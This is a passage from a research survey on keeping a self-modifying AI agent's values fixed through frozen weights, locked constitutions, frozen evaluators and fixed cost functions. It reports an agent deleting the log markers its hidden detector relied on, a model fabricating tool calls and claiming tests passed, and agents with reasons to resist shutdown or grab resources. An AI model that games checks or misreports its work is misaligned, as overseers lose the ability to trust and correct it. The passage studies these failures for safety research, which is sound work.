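Freezing the weights fixes which contexts lead the agent to give an unrequested refund, but the probability that the agent meets one of those contexts depends on its memory. Suppose that before deployment this probability is one in 10,000. If the update routine then saves a note that triggers refunds, and the harness loads that note for every customer, the probability can rise from 0.01% to 100% in one step. An update routine that keeps whatever led to good ratings will tend to find such notes, because refunds lead to good ratings.

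The reply also makes values too easy to preserve. Lu and colleagues prompted a model to play an angel or a demon without changing its weights. If the model's values are everything F would do in any context, they include the conduct of both characters, and freezing F preserves both. But a designer who wants to preserve values usually wants the agent to keep acting like one of them. If the shop's agent offers unrequested refunds for as long as a note stays in its memory, it has a lasting disposition that its model alone lacks, so the agent's values have changed even if the model's have not.

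Frozen weights would be a satisfactory core if the model's behavior, F(H(s, m)), were acceptable for every situation s and every memory m that the agent could come to have. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that training can bring a model closer to this, at least for memories of past ratings. Freezing the weights would then protect the model's resistance to such memories from later training, but it can't create resistance in a model that lacks it.

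### A text that the agent cannot edit

The designer can also fix part of the context. With a locked text k that the harness loads every time, the agent's action becomes

a_t = F(H(k, s_t, m_t))

The text that the model reads in every exchange might be a constitution, a document that sets out the agent's values and limits, such as the principles that *Ouroboros* protects from the agent's edits. Even an unlocked self-description can work like a constitution, as Tallam points out, because editing it can change the model's conduct immediately. Locking the text prevents the agent from changing itself this way.

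A locked text does not gradually lose its meaning, because the harness reloads it word for word. Agents often summarise their memories to save space, and then summarise the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored preferences can shift in this process, and how biases that build up in memory can move an agent away from its original instructions. For example, "never refund more than 20 euros without asking" might become "keep refunds low and ask if unsure", and later "be careful with refunds". An operator could also use the locked text as a fixed reference to check the memory against.

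A strict text may make an agent less likely to change it. In Liu and colleagues' Moltbook experiment, agents whose SOUL files started with strong safety rules made few changes to them, although they were free to.

A lock cannot fix how much the text influences the model. Shao and colleagues added a reminder to SE-Agent's prompt that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Its refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 28% of the 45 percentage points it had lost. It still solved 60% of the programming problems, the same share as without the reminder. The effect of reminders varied even more in Liu and colleagues' results, ranging from complete success in sales to no effect in customer service, both with GPT-5.2.

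These reminders were short additions to a prompt. A model trained on its constitution might follow it much more reliably, but neither study tested that. Tallam's restored description is closer to a constitution because it set out how the agent should reason in general, and the agent largely failed to follow it. But the agent had built up its memory under a different description. If the careful description had been locked in from the beginning, the agent might have stored different lessons. Tallam did not include that condition, which would be the most direct test of a protected text.

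Notes can also change how the model applies the text. Suppose the constitution forbids unrequested refunds, and the agent stores a note that customers who mention a delay are really asking for their money back. The model might then refund all of them without breaking the rule as it interprets it.

A constitution can only affect the agent if its text reaches the model. A harness might shorten the text when the context gets too long, or an agent that can rewrite its harness might remove the line of code that loads it. The file would still pass a checksum, but it would have no effect on the agent. The designer therefore also has to protect the code that puts the constitution into the context.

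## Freezing only the infrastructure around the model

A designer who cannot freeze an agent's values can instead freeze the infrastructure that controls what the agent may do and which of its changes take effect. This infrastructure includes the evaluator, the rule for accepting a change, the permissions, the spending limits, the versions stored for rollback and the stop command. All of it is ordinary code and data in known files, so a reference monitor can protect it the same way it protects the refund limit.

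### Why the fixed parts should sit outside the agent

The blog post *The Autoresearch Pattern* (2026) uses autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to make the case for freezing the infrastructure. Autoresearch gives an agent the code for training a small language model. The agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score, then keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it if not. It runs about 100 experiments a night. It cannot edit the evaluation function or the keep-or-revert rule. If it could, the post argues, it would eventually raise its score by changing the measure, which is often easier than improving the model. Even an agent that isn't hostile could do this, simply by trying many changes and keeping whatever scores well. *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness with machine-checked proofs, gives a similar example, in which an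 agent can get a passing result by weakening the theorem it was supposed to prove.

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give a theoretical reason for keeping safety rules outside a program's "write perimeter", meaning everything the program can write to. They consider a program that can read its own source code, simulate itself and rewrite any part of itself. They prove that its changes can reach every region of the code, including any safety rule, so nothing inside the program guarantees that the rule will survive. The proof is about an idealised program, and they find no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves. But the advice hardly depends on the proof, since any agent with permission to write to a file can change the rules in it.

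The research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026) follows this advice. It edits its own harness, but a separate kernel scores its solutions, ignores the agent's account of what it ran, and rejects any self-edit that alters a kernel file by even one byte. The kernel also ends a run that reaches its spending limit and holds a self-edit for review if its gain looks suspiciously large.

None of this shows that values can't be frozen. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments with networks, such as Lee and colleagues' finding that 100 contrary examples removed refusals even with half or more of a model's layers frozen. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of self-improving harnesses, does make a similar distinction between what a lock can and can't protect. Read-only storage reliably stops an agent from altering its evaluator or logs, whereas checks on its memories and learned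 rules mainly detect problems that already exist.

### Ouroboros

The most detailed recent example is *Ouroboros*, an agent from August 2026 that rewrites its own harness. A launcher and supervisor start the agent, monitor its processes and handle the emergency stop. The agent may change only the contents of a separate repository, which include its task loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and even the code that reviews its changes.

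The owner chooses one of three modes. In *light* mode, the agent cannot edit its repository. In *advanced* mode, it can make ordinary edits, but not to the files that govern it. In *pro* mode, it can also propose edits to those files, and reviewers decide whether to accept them. So that part of the core is immutable only in the first two modes.

One change came about because people noticed that the agent sometimes sent the same message twice. The agent traced the fault and wrote a guard against duplicates. A change like this goes through the following steps:

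1. The agent edits its files and stages the edit, which marks it as ready to become part of the repository.
2. Ordinary code checks the version number, the size of the files and the boundaries around private data.
3. The harness computes a fingerprint of the staged edit, which works like a checksum.
4. Several language models review the edit against a constitution. If too few of them respond, the edit cannot pass. In one setting, another reviewer looks for effects on the rest of the repository, but the owner can choose a cheaper setting that skips this.
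5. The harness computes the fingerprint again and aborts if the edit has changed since the review began.
6. The edit becomes part of the code that runs later tasks. If the new version crashes, the system returns to an earlier one.

The harness reloads the constitution from disk on every pass through the task loop and never shortens it. The agent cannot delete or demote its first five principles, numbered 0 to 4. Under principle 0, the agent should act as an agent rather than a passive tool, but should not use this as a reason to bypass review or resist being shut down, rolled back or replaced. Principle 1 covers continuity of memory and identity, and principle 2 directs the agent to fix whole classes of errors rather than single cases. Principle 3 requires review of self-modifications, and principle 4 allows the agent to rewrite itself, though not to delete its identity profile. These principles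 mostly concern how the agent may change rather than what it should favour. The principle that claims should rest on evidence is number 6, outside the protected core.

The operator's controls do not depend on the constitution. When the operator sends the command `/panic`, the supervisor reads it before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which cannot raise it with its ordinary tools.

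The developers have run one copy, called Hope, since February 2026. By 6 August it had been running for 161 days, handled over 222,000 public messages and dealt with about 3,600 people through seven channels, including email, voice and Discord. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. It made 1,085 changes to its own code, and reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of its attempted changes. Model use cost $110,600.

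The developers recorded no case in which Hope resisted a shutdown, but they describe an incident in which nearly all the unsaved work in its folder was deleted and a rescue routine started before an operator reset the system. They take this as a reason to keep an agent's mechanisms for preserving its work separate from the operator's power to stop it. The agent may develop those mechanisms, but must not be able to override the operator's power to stop it.

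This is good evidence that an agent can keep rewriting its harness for months while the outer controls stay in place. It is weaker evidence that the controls kept Hope well behaved, because the developers studied only this deployment in detail, didn't compare it with one that lacked the controls, and ran it on models that had their own safety training.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, built around a frozen language model, and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step, a fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The program then tests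 the copy on a benchmark and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A child agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. This was useful because the line that led to the best agent included two such drops in score.

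The model, the benchmark, the archive and the selection of parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed the archive and parent selection to save computation, and suggest letting future agents edit both. Some systems have since moved in this direction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a system called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

Fixing the model does not make such a system predictable either. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-improvement levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. An agent that writes itself new tools may enlarge that set, and its progress can then come in jumps even with frozen weights.

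In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make their agents more honest about their own work. With a long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without having used the tool. It might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The harness added markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, and a detection function checked for fabricated calls by looking for these markers in the model's own text. The agents could not see this function. Each agent received a score between 0 and 2.

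One agent legitimately scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications without solving the problem. It removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers, and without them the detection function found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking and report that it happened more often when agents could see the detection function. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

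The evaluator was frozen and hidden throughout the run, but the agent changed the log that the evaluator read, much as EURISKO's H59 added its name to the list of discoverers. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Judging by this run, that part would also have to produce the log.

A fixed evaluator can fail even if nobody interferes with its inputs. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official verifier passed 387 of 445 trials by Ouroboros. The developers found that one of these had satisfied a weak check without completing the task and asked the benchmark's maintainers to score it zero. In *Infinity Machine*, the operator wrote two verifiers that agents could exploit for a whole iteration before anyone fixed them.

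### Signed goals and a structural auditor

The frozen infrastructure could also include a statement of the agent's goals. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a stack of five:

G = (G₀, G₁, G₂, G₃, G₄)

G₀ is an immutable safety constitution, G₁ the agent's founding mission, G₂ the owner's goal, G₃ a self-improvement aim the agent derives from experience, and G₄ the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The stack carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the text. The agent may adopt a new G₃ on its own only if the aim stays within the existing goals, adds no permissions, can be measured and reversed, and has a limit on time or cost.

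A separate system, which the agent cannot write to, holds the permissions, evaluator, logs and stop mechanism. It accepts a changed agent A′ in place of A only if all of these hold:

- Perf(A′) − Perf(A) ≥ τ_p on tasks that the agent has not seen
- Safe(A′) ≥ τ_s
- Risk(A′) − Risk(A) ≤ τ_r
- any new permissions are among those already approved
- the origin of the change is on record and the owner can undo it

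The τ's are thresholds that the agent cannot change. The condition on risk compares each version only with the one before, so if τ_r is 0.01, fifty accepted changes could raise the risk by 0.5. The safety threshold is absolute, so it would prevent this if the safety test detects the same risk.

Yang's paper presents a design without an implementation, and some of its rules would be much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary code can check whether a new list of permissions adds anything to the old one, but it can't easily determine whether one goal is a narrower version of another. If the shop's owner sets the goal "keep customers satisfied" and the agent derives the aim "raise the average rating", someone has to judge whether the second narrows the first or is a different goal, because a signature only verifies who wrote the original words.

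A smaller core could leave goals out altogether. In one such design, the agent is a population of sub-agents and can change its structure only by creating a sub-agent, merging several into one, or deleting one. An immutable auditor checks each operation against fixed rules, counts it against a budget and records it in a log that nobody can rewrite. The auditor is simple enough that people might be able to verify it completely, which is hard to imagine for a panel of language models. But because it doesn't evaluate goals, it would let the shop's agent create a sub-agent to collect five-star ratings by any permitted means, and would only log the operation and count it against the budget.

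### What theory requires of a reliable change

If the frozen core includes the rule for accepting changes, the designer has to choose a good rule in advance. Three recent theoretical works examine what such a rule can guarantee.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that changes its own way of learning can still learn. An agent that becomes flexible enough can fit any set of past examples, including random ones, and a good fit then says nothing about new cases. The VC dimension measures this flexibility. For a family of yes-or-no predictors, it is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Wang and colleagues' condition is

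VC(G_reach(u)) ≤ K < ∞

Here u is the utility function the agent uses to judge changes to itself, and G_reach(u) contains every predictor it could come to use through changes that u favours. K can be any finite number. They prove that the agent keeps a guarantee of learning for every possible data distribution if and only if this condition is met.

Suppose the shop's agent predicts that a customer will be satisfied wherever a polynomial of degree d is positive. Such predictors have VC dimension d + 1, so with ten past customers, degree 9 is enough to reproduce any ten outcomes. Raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, so an agent that values a closer fit might keep raising it and learn less and less about the next customer. It might still predict well in practice, since real data are rarely the worst case, but it would have lost the guarantee.

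Their remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts a change only if the new predictor belongs to a family of limited flexibility, chosen beforehand, and if

new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

Validation error is the error on separate test data, ε is the largest likely gap between it and the true error, and τ is the improvement the designer wants to guarantee. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, an agent with a validation error of 0.30 needs a successor at 0.25 or below. The agent's true error is then at least 0.28 and the successor's at most 0.27, so the true error falls by at least 0.01.

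This guarantee depends on what Wang and colleagues call gate integrity. An agent that could edit the gate might find weakening it useful, so the gate must be immutable, enforced from outside, or protected by another gate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, which they do not fully solve. Their result gives defenders of frozen infrastructure a mathematical reason to freeze the acceptance rule in particular.

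Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, consider an agent A_k = (M, C_k) with a fixed model M and a harness C_k that changes from step to step. A new harness may fix some failures while spoiling tasks that used to go well. Let Z_k be the share of attempts that currently fail. Let λ be the least that a change must add to the overall average reward through its gains on failed tasks, and δ the most by which it may alter the reward on successful tasks, on average and in either direction. The change is sure to raise the overall reward if

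λ > (1 − Z_k) δ

For an agent that fails 20% of the time, with δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Failed tasks make up a fifth of the total, so the average reward on them has to rise by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent fails only 5% of the time, the rise must exceed 0.95, which means turning nearly every failure into a complete success. Cai and colleagues show that their rule therefore cannot confirm improvement above a certain level of performance, even where improvement is possible. A second rule, which uses evidence of what each change actually loses on the successful tasks, can confirm improvement beyond that level.

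In both theories, the designer supplies the measure of success. If the shop's measure is the star rating, the note about refunds may well pass, because it raises the ratings of dissatisfied customers and has little effect on those of satisfied ones. Cai and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, even though the agent would be giving away the shop's money.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between a measure and the thing it stands for. It proves that no automatic gate that works for all programs can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate with a time limit avoids this problem because a candidate doesn't have time to run the whole gate inside itself, but such a gate can guarantee improvement only within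 the time limit.

Their example of what can go wrong involves no such trick. An agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the benchmark's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve correctly has fallen from 10 to 5. A perfectly reliable gate would have accepted every update. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

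### What gets past a frozen gate

Frozen infrastructure limits which actions an agent can take, but the model and its context still determine which of the permitted actions it chooses. Suppose the shop limits each refund to 20 euros, and its agent learns to value only high ratings. With 1,000 customers a day, the agent could give away 20,000 euros a day without breaking the limit. A defender of frozen infrastructure can reply that the designer should add a daily limit of, say, 500 euros. That limit would hold whatever the agent values, and nobody would have to understand its weights to be sure of that.

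This reply works well for harms that ordinary code can count, such as money spent or files deleted. It doesn't help much when the harm lies in the meaning of a permitted action. A medical assistant needs permission to send messages, and that permission covers both "go to the emergency room" and "try some deep breathing". To tell them apart, the gate has to assess the patient's situation.

The obvious way to give a gate this understanding is to put a language model in it, as Ouroboros does, but the model's judgement of what is harmful then comes from its own training. The gate therefore relies on learned values, which it was supposed to do without. The paper on *Ouroboros* acknowledges that reviewers based on language models can share the agent's blind spots. If each of three reviewers independently misses 10% of bad changes, all three miss only 0.1%. But if the reviewers have similar training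 and none of them recognises a type that makes up 5% of bad changes, at least 5% of bad changes get through no matter how many reviewers the designer adds.

Defenders can answer that a reviewer is easier to keep stable than the agent. It doesn't have to learn from the agent's work, so its weights can stay frozen and its memory empty, and the operator can choose a model from a different developer. That removes most of the ways an agent's conduct drifts through its memory. The reviewer still has to read whatever the agent proposes, so its input keeps changing, and its judgement may have been wrong from the start. But a frozen model's test results stay valid, so the operator can test the reviewer in advance on a set of good and bad changes.

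Swapping the agent's own model raises a related problem. Operators have good reasons to do this, and a harness can work with many models. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness their system had evolved, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% in the original harness. If F is the old model and F′ the new one, an agent with a locked constitution k goes from F(H(k, s, m)) to F′(H(k, s, m)). Every frozen file still passes its checksum, but a different network now interprets the constitution. Ouroboros's developers treat this as a serious risk because their agent can select its own models, and a new one may refuse different requests with no visible change to the rest of the system. They therefore make the choice of model a configuration change that leaves an audit record.

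A stricter designer could add the choice of model to the frozen core. This would close the gap, but the core would be harder to describe as only infrastructure, since it would include a set of weights chosen partly for the values they produce. The agent also could not use a better model until the operator approved it.

Another objection is that the operator may lose the ability to correct the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the researchers behind the Two-Gate rule, argues that external controls certify only a system's current behavior. It says a self-modifying agent should remain teachable, meaning that corrections can still change its later decisions after any self-modification the controls allow. Its example is an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less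 weight. If the agent halved that weight ten times, each correction would have about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent could meanwhile keep doing its tasks well and passing familiar tests. The stop command would still work, but telling the agent what it had done wrong would barely change its later decisions.

This shows that a gate should test more than present performance. Wang and colleagues propose such tests, for instance checking after each change that a small batch of corrections still has an effect. They regard these tests as additions to existing controls, so their argument counts more against relying on permissions and stop commands alone than against freezing the infrastructure. More generally, a gate can check only what somebody thought to include. As Chen and colleagues put it, a change that passes has complied with the controls represented at that step, which may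 leave out some of what users need.

Defenders can also say that they never meant to freeze the agent's values. A designer who could freeze them would have to get them right the first time, and Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which protects its original goal, would resist attempts to correct a mistake in that goal. With frozen infrastructure, values may drift, but the operator can still stop the agent, restore an earlier version and try again. This is a real advantage, but it depends on someone noticing the drift, and restoring an earlier version doesn't recover money the agent has already refunded.

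To catch the drift automatically, the designer could put some of the values into the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues suggest including safety in the criteria their system uses to select agents. The shop's evaluator might deduct the cost of every unrequested refund from the rating. The refund note would then lower the agent's score, and the gate would reject the note. But someone would have to define an unrequested refund in a way the evaluator can compute, and the deduction would affect only which changes are kept. While serving a customer, the agent would still choose its actions with the model, without using the evaluator.

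## Putting the goals in a separate, fixed component

A designer could also build the evaluator into the agent, which would then compare possible actions by a fixed measure before taking one. Such designs put the goals in their own component, apart from the parts that learn how the world works. If the separation holds, the designer can freeze the goals and let everything else keep learning.

### LeCun's fixed cost

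Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta, sketched such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It plans its actions in a loop:

1. Perception turns the sensor readings x into an estimate of the current state of the world, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
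4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. Lower is better.
5. The actor changes the proposed actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again. The modules are differentiable, which means that the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost.
6. Once it has found a cheap enough plan, the agent carries out the first action or first few, looks at the world again and starts over.
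7. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

Another module, the configurator, adjusts all the others to the task at hand.

In symbols, the agent looks for the actions that minimise

C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

where T is the number of steps it plans ahead. The cost of a single state is

C(s) = u₁ IC₁(s) + … + u_k IC_k(s) + v₁ TC₁(s) + … + v_l TC_l(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designer writes. For a robot, they might measure the strain on a joint, the charge in the battery or the heat of a nearby fire. LeCun also suggests terms for curiosity, for human company and praise, and for the joy or pain of people nearby. The TC terms make up the critic, a network that learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification, so that the agent's behaviour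 doesn't drift. The rest of the objective can change:

| Part of the objective | What sets it | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Enc and Pred | training | yes, as the agent learns |
| intrinsic terms IC | the designer | no |
| critic terms TC | training on past intrinsic costs | yes |
| weights u and v | the configurator | yes, from task to task |

The critic trains on the agent's own records. It takes a past state s[τ] from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, and adjusts itself to reduce

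(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

Suppose the shop's agent has an intrinsic term that rises if the till is short at closing time. At noon, after many refunds, the critic predicts that the term will be 2 at closing, but it turns out to be 5. The squared error is 9, and training raises the critic's prediction for similar noons. Without a critic, an agent that plans only as far as lunchtime would ignore the evening.

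In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun divides the objective into a task and guardrails. The task objective measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are immutable terms meant to ensure safety, and the planner applies them to every state along the way:

Task(s[T]) + Guard(s[1]) + … + Guard(s[T])

LeCun presents this as a way to make AI systems controllable and safe by design instead of by fine-tuning.

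Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent where a parcel is, and the agent plans one step ahead, choosing the action with the lowest total cost. The task cost is 5 minus the star rating that the world model predicts. The guardrail adds one point for every 5 euros of refund that nobody requested. The world model predicts five stars for a 15-euro refund and four for a plain answer. The total is 0 + 3 = 3 for the refund and 1 + 0 = 1 for the answer, so the agent answers the question. Past ratings can change the agent's predictions but not the guardrail.

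The agent's choice can still change. If the predicted rating for a plain answer falls to one star, answering has a task cost of 4, and the agent issues the refund instead. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh any guardrail that is just one term in a sum. The designer can rule out unrequested refunds by giving them a guardrail cost above 4, since the task cost can never exceed 4.

The weights in the sum need protection too. LeCun's 2022 design lets the configurator adjust the weight on each intrinsic term so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator set the weight on the shop's guardrail to 0.2, the penalty for the refund would be 0.6 and the agent would issue it, even though the guardrail's formula had not changed. The gate in Cloud and colleagues' grid experiment also had this weakness.

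Some actions bypass the cost module. Planning is slow, and LeCun's agent can plan for only one complex task at a time, so it trains a policy module to reproduce the actions it planned. It can then use this module to act immediately, without the world model or the cost module. On familiar tasks, the fixed cost terms would therefore fail Anderson's requirement that a protected core always be invoked. The policy module learned from plans that took the guardrails into account, so it will probably respect them in similar situations, but later training can alter this learned disposition.

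Much of what people mean by values would also lie outside the fixed part. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) place basic needs such as hunger and pain in the intrinsic cost, and use changes in the critic to represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. LeCun adds that an agent can acquire terms in the critic by watching an expert and inferring the expert's goal. An agent built this way could keep a permanent aversion to running out of battery even as its sense of fairness changed.

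### A steering subsystem in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, thinks the human brain has a similar division. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) introduces his series of posts, which describes the brain as using model-based reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards and plans with a model of the world. On this account, more than 90% of the brain by volume is a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering subsystem that the genes largely wire in advance. It contains the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

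The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem through the signals it sends. For example, suppose a child thinks of going to the bakery. The thought arises in the learning subsystem, where learned predictors estimate what it will lead to, such as a sweet taste in the next few minutes. The steering subsystem combines these estimates with its own information, such as the child's hunger, and rates the thought. If the rating is good, the thought persists and the child sets off; if it is bad, another thought replaces it. When the child bites into a bun, the steering subsystem sends a signal for the actual taste, and the predictors adjust. Over many such episodes, the child comes to like the idea of the bakery, a preference that no gene could have specified.

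Part of the evidence for the division is that some animals process the same sense in two places. Mammals process vision in the cortex, which learns, and also in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, probably a bird, and triggers an escape. Byrnes argues that the genes could not have wired this reflex to the visual cortex, because they cannot specify in advance which of its cells will come to represent birds. Fruit flies likewise send smell signals both to a region that learns and to another with more innate responses. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that turns their attention to faces.

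Byrnes also reports that the telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the parts of the brain that learn from scratch, takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This supports the idea that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem, but it has little bearing on where goals come from. High-functioning sociopaths are more relevant, because they can reason, plan and answer questions about ethics correctly but lack the usual motives to act on the answers. If this description is accurate, human social motives can vary a good deal without a matching change in intelligence.

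The theory is Byrnes's own synthesis, and he does not present it as a consensus among neuroscientists. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it remarkable and predicts that it will be useful for AI alignment. The exact boundary between the brain's fixed and learning parts is less certain than the existence of innate drives. For example, LeCun compares the fixed intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning subsystem.

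This design is attractive for AI because future builders of a brain-like system would have what Byrnes calls a reward function slot in their source code, where they could put whatever they liked. An engineer could find that slot and lock it, just as they could lock the refund limit.

### Aligning the part that selects goals

A designer might concentrate on getting the steering part of an agent right, even without making it immutable. The other parts work towards whatever goals it selects, and it is smaller than the whole agent, so this should be somewhat easier than getting everything right.

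The method depends on the kind of agent. In a brain-like agent, the designer might prompt the network to represent something worth pursuing, such as human flourishing, and then strengthen the connections from that representation to the critic. In a language-model agent, much of the selection happens in words. The harness prompts the model for a plan to achieve a stated goal, the model breaks the goal into subgoals, and the agent works through them. The designer can write the top-level goal, which might include accepting correction, and people can read the resulting subgoals.

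This is a reasonable argument about where to direct effort, though its supporters concede that these methods would match human values only roughly. They also leave open whether a goal defined by learned representations will change as the agent keeps learning. An agent trained on rewards may also develop its own goal-seeking machinery outside the part that the designer reserved for goals. In a language-model agent, the stated goal is text in the context and has the same limits as a locked constitution.

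### Whether a fixed reward fixes the values

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes doubts that LeCun's intrinsic cost would produce a safe agent. Some of the terms LeCun suggests for this cost would set the agent against its operators. An agent penalized for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. A curious agent has a reason to get around people who give it nothing new to explore. Byrnes doesn't think a designer can simply leave such terms out. An agent probably needs curiosity to learn at all, and many other aims, such as inventing a better solar cell, also give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

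LeCun's terms for the joy and pain of nearby people are supposed to push the agent in the opposite direction. Even if they worked, the agent would weigh them against its other intrinsic terms, and they might not prevail. LeCun does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes imagines a method. People watch video from a robot and rate each frame on things such as whether a nearby person is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings. The designer then freezes this network and installs it as an intrinsic term, so the fixed part of the agent is itself a trained network.

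The frozen network would have to rate situations that the raters never saw. It might well give a high rating to a scene in which the robot keeps people strapped to beds and drugged until they praise it. The critic has a similar problem because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in the agent's past.

Planning makes these errors more dangerous, because a planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, and the critic correctly estimates that 999 of them have costs of 2 or more. The last plan has a true cost of 50, but the critic estimates it at −5. An agent that picks the lowest estimate will choose this plan every time, while a random choice would land on it once in a thousand times. For the frozen network, Byrnes gives the example of a robot that edits films of happy people and finds that certain odd textures raise the score.

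One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module would read the agent's internal estimate of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the frozen network's errors, but thought it would not remove them. Those internal signals would also be much harder for people to label than video, and they change as the agent learns.

Byrnes singles out the intrinsic cost, although LeCun's paper sets out a vision and treats most of its modules briefly. He argues that this module has to be solved first, because researchers who solved everything else would have a recipe for capable agents with no regard for people. Three years later, in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), he still describes the safe use of such systems as an open problem.

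Even a well-chosen reward would not determine what the agent comes to favour. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward shapes the computations inside a network but does not usually become the network's goal. An agent rewarded for picking up trash develops routines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. It may then pursue trash without caring about the reward.

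Two copies of the shop's agent, one in Lyon and one in Porto, can show how the same reward leads to different values. Both have a frozen rule that gives 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 otherwise. Each copy keeps an estimate V for every action it could take, starting from 0, and after each attempt moves the estimate halfway towards the reward r:

V′ = V + 0.5 (r − V)

In Lyon, the agent happens to begin by explaining delays, and three satisfied customers raise its estimate for explaining to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. In Porto, it begins with refunds, and its estimate for refunds rises in the same way. If each copy now takes the action with the highest estimate, the Lyon copy keeps explaining delays and the Porto copy keeps giving refunds, even though their reward rules are identical.

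A fixed reward does correct some mistakes. If the Porto copy came to favour ignoring its customers, it would receive 0 each time it did so and halve its estimate. But this corrects only actions the agent has tried, which is too late if one of them does irreversible damage. The rule also doesn't penalise refunds, so it would never correct those. And an agent may avoid experiences that would change what it favours. Byrnes gives the example of avoiding heroin, which the brain's reward system would presumably rate highly.

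This gap between reward and values is narrower in LeCun's planner than in an agent that was only trained on rewards, because the planner calculates the intrinsic cost of predicted states when it chooses an action. The fixed terms directly influence what the agent does over the next T steps. Beyond that, the planner relies on the critic, which depends on what the agent has experienced. The gap also exists in Byrnes's account of people. Byrnes traces every human desire directly or indirectly to innate drives, but a wish to get out of debt, for example, develops from those drives together with what a person has learned about money.

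### Whether anyone could write the fixed function

Another objection is that nobody could write the fixed function for a complex goal. A stock example is an agent that should maximise the number of paperclips in the world. If its utility function counts the paperclips its camera can see, the score drops whenever the camera turns away, so the agent does best by staring at the ones it has. The function would also stop working properly if someone gave the agent a different camera. A function of the agent's internal estimate of the world could include paperclips out of sight, but the designer would have to know, before the network is trained, how it will represent them.

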